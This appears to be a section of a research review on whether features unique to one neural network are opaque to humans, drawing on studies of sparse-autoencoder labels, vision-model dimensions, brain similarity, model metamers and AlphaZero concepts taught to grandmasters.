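A feature that other models lack is a problem for supervision mainly if people can't understand it. People can easily see what Qwen's Communist Party feature does, for example, even though it has no linear counterpart in Llama. The level of concern therefore depends on how often unshared features are also hard for people to understand.

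### Labels for language-model features

Paulo and Belrose had an automated system label each feature in two of their Pythia-160M dictionaries. A label's score was its accuracy in predicting which of 200 text passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Features that appeared in more of the nine dictionaries tended to score higher, but many that appeared in only one also had good labels. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its nominal partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words.

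Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 with 14 passages per feature. Labels were right about every passage 4.5 times as often for stable features as for unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features, but in 21% of the labels for features that reappeared in just 5% to 10% of other runs.

The "substring" percentages cover only labels that scored above 0.7, which is a low threshold. As the paper describes the test, 12 of the 14 passages activated the feature, so always answering "active" would score about 0.86. The perfect scores are more informative because they also require correct answers on the two random passages.

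Unstable features therefore have worse labels on average, but many are mundane and easy to understand, such as "words starting with 'wr'". Other labels are odd lists, such as words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of", possibly because the SAE mixed several features in one entry. Both studies also compared dictionaries of a single network rather than of separate networks.

### What a label can't establish

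A plausible label is weak evidence that anyone understands a feature, since even features of networks with random weights often get one. High scores can also mislead when a feature is rare, because active passages are much more common in the tests than in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its label correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. The label scores 0.9 on a balanced test. In 100,000 ordinary passages, it would match 90 of the 100 active passages but also 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of its matches would be correct. A label such as "legal text" could score well in this way even if the feature responds to something much more specific that nobody has identified.

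These labels also describe only when a feature is active, so the model may use it for something the label doesn't mention. Because the labelling was automated, a good score doesn't show that a person would understand the feature.

A poor label doesn't show that people can't understand the feature. In Gerasimov and colleagues' test, a language model wrote each label from only 15 passages, which may be too few to reveal a subtle pattern.

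### People's judgments of image models

The most direct test of whether unshared features are opaque to people comes from vision. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, compared 162 image models and asked people to do the labelling. Instead of SAEs, they used each model's similarity scores for every pair of 22,248 photographs of objects. They approximated this table of similarities, S, as

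S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per photograph and 50 columns, and none of its entries are negative. Each column is a dimension, which might have high values for pictures of animals, for instance. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its one-to-one partners in the other 161 models, adjusted so that 0 means chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

Online participants labelled 1,059 of the 8,100 dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones, so people usually could not interpret the dimensions that these models did not share.

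Unshared dimensions mattered about as much as shared ones for approximating S. A dimension's universality had almost no correlation (0.08) with how much worse the approximation became without it. But a dimension can matter for similarities without contributing to a skill. If better models owed their extra ability to unshared dimensions, their average universality should be lower. Among the 101 models with available scores, average universality had almost no correlation (−0.04) with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test.

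Some of the opaque dimensions may be artefacts, because repeated factorizations of the same model don't agree perfectly. Mahner and colleagues also note that their method can't separate features in superposition, so a dimension that looks meaningless could be a mixture of several meaningful ones.

The unshared dimensions that people could interpret mostly concerned low-level properties such as color and texture, while the universal ones grouped objects by kind. This resembles the contrast between substrings and phrases in GPT-2. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports the related finding that more interpretable features transfer more easily between representations. But when Wang and colleagues compared Pythia language models with each other and with Mamba, the more complex features tended to match less well, so we can't assume that the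 features language models don't share are superficial.

### Shared dimensions and the brain

Researchers can also avoid labels by checking whether the human brain responds to the same properties of an image as a network does. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, used brain scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs. They split the activations of image networks into more than 200,000 principal components. For each component, they measured universality, which is how well other networks' activations predict it, and brain similarity, which is how well the scans predict it.

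Most components scored near zero on both measures. Across 20 networks that differed only in their seed, the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61. It was 0.65 across 19 architectures and 0.68 across nine training tasks. Components with more variance tend to score higher on both measures, which partly explains these correlations. After the researchers controlled for the components' rank by variance, the correlations fell to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32. Hardly any components were similar to the brain but absent from other networks.

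The most universal components also had more recognizable content. Near the networks' output, the 100 most universal components grouped photographs by meaning. Image similarities based on these components had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities between the images' captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal components.

Untrained networks also shared components, although these were much less similar to the brain, so recurrence across networks doesn't by itself show that a component reflects something learned. The scans record responses to photographs, not what people could learn to recognize, so people might still be able to understand a component with a low brain similarity score.

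Two other results fit the same pattern. According to *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), Hosseini and colleagues found that the inputs on which models disagree most with each other are also those on which models and brains diverge. In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, 14 of 30 independently trained networks organized their concepts similarly, and those 14 matched a model of human semantics better than the other 16 did.

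### Noise or specialization

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that many differences between systems are useful adaptations, which would make unshared features more of a concern than if they were mostly noise. An organism's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people. For a neural network, the equivalent constraints include its architecture, training data and objective. On this view, a feature could be useful to one system and foreign to all others.

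Much of their evidence comes from animals with different senses and needs, so it has little bearing on two language models trained on similar text. Their hypothesis would predict a lot of overlap between such models, and it is more relevant to the gap between models and people. Bosch and colleagues point out that most standard image classifiers rely more on texture, and less on shape, than people do. Models can therefore share a tendency that people lack, and comparing the models only with one another would not reveal it.

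### What vision and hearing models ignore

A network can also differ from people in what it ignores. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested this with vision and hearing models. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network as a natural image or sound. The researchers made each one by adjusting random noise until the activations matched. If a stage computes only x₁ + x₂, for example, it can't distinguish (3, 1) from (−50, 54), although a network that computes x₁ − x₂ can.

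People then sorted the images into 16 categories or identified a spoken word from a list of 793. They recognized metamers from early stages of the networks well, but did worse on those from later stages. For ten standard vision models, their accuracy was near chance on metamers from the last stages, even though the models still recognized these metamers as well as the natural images. Many of the late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise. Training models to rely less on texture didn't make their metamers easier for people to recognize.

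Other models often failed to recognize the metamers too. Across 219 stages of vision models and 144 stages of hearing models, the metamers that people recognized best tended to be the ones that other models recognized best. This suggests that each network ignores many things that people and other models do not. Some of this can be avoided with adversarial training, which includes images or sounds altered slightly to fool the model. It made metamers more recognizable to both people and other models.

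These results are only indirect evidence for the worry, because a model can ignore a difference between inputs without knowing anything that people don't. After correction for multiple tests, how well a model predicted brain responses had no significant correlation with how recognizable its metamers were. Comparisons with the brain are therefore limited, since a model can predict brain activity well and still treat two inputs as equivalent when they look completely different to people.

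### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People already recognize objects and words well, so these studies can't show whether superhuman ability depends on concepts that people lack. Chess is a better test. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its activations encode many human chess concepts. A system can therefore share concepts with people without learning from them.

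Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the procedure:

1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. These are likely to involve something the program learned late in training.
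2. For each position, compare the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with others that it considered and rejected. Look for a sparse direction in its activations that consistently separates the two.
3. Test whether the concept is teachable. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on the current version's move choices in positions that illustrate the concept, then test it on new ones. The earlier version must initially agree with the current one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
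4. Test whether the concept is new. Try to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first on 17,184 positions from its own games and then on the same number from human games. Keep the concept only if its own games always give the better fit. This step removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass step 3 and about 17 would also pass step 4.

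Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the concepts, before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and all four improved. In one example position, most players would continue on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters learned from examples like this, so people may be able to learn a concept that nobody has named.

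The concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual human principles. The researchers suspect that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in a position, and that AlphaZero doesn't. If so, some of AlphaZero's features that seem unshared may be unfamiliar combinations of shared ones.

The improvement suggests that people did not yet share some of AlphaZero's concepts but could learn them. However, the sample was only four players, and practice may explain part of the gain. The players were also among the best in the world, so a less expert supervisor might not have learned the same concepts.

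The study can't show how many concepts are impossible to share, because step 3 removes those that are hard to teach even to another network. The 97.6% isn't an estimate of that number either, because many of the rejected candidates may have been concepts that the earlier version already had, or patterns that applied to only one position. The student was also an earlier version of the same network, which may have made it easier to teach than an unrelated one.

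Step 4 is also limited because it compares games rather than what players understand. A grandmaster may know a plan that rarely appears in human games. The difference between the two sets of games was also fairly small. In the layer where the researchers looked for new concepts, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, a difference of about 5%.

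The same method would be harder to apply to language models because they learn mostly from human text, so it is less clear which of their concepts are new to people. It might work best in areas such as mathematics, where people can compare a model's solutions with human ones and check both.

If people learn a concept in such a test, it is shareable, but a failure would be less informative. The concept might be beyond them, or the researchers might have extracted the wrong direction, chosen poor examples or allowed too little time.
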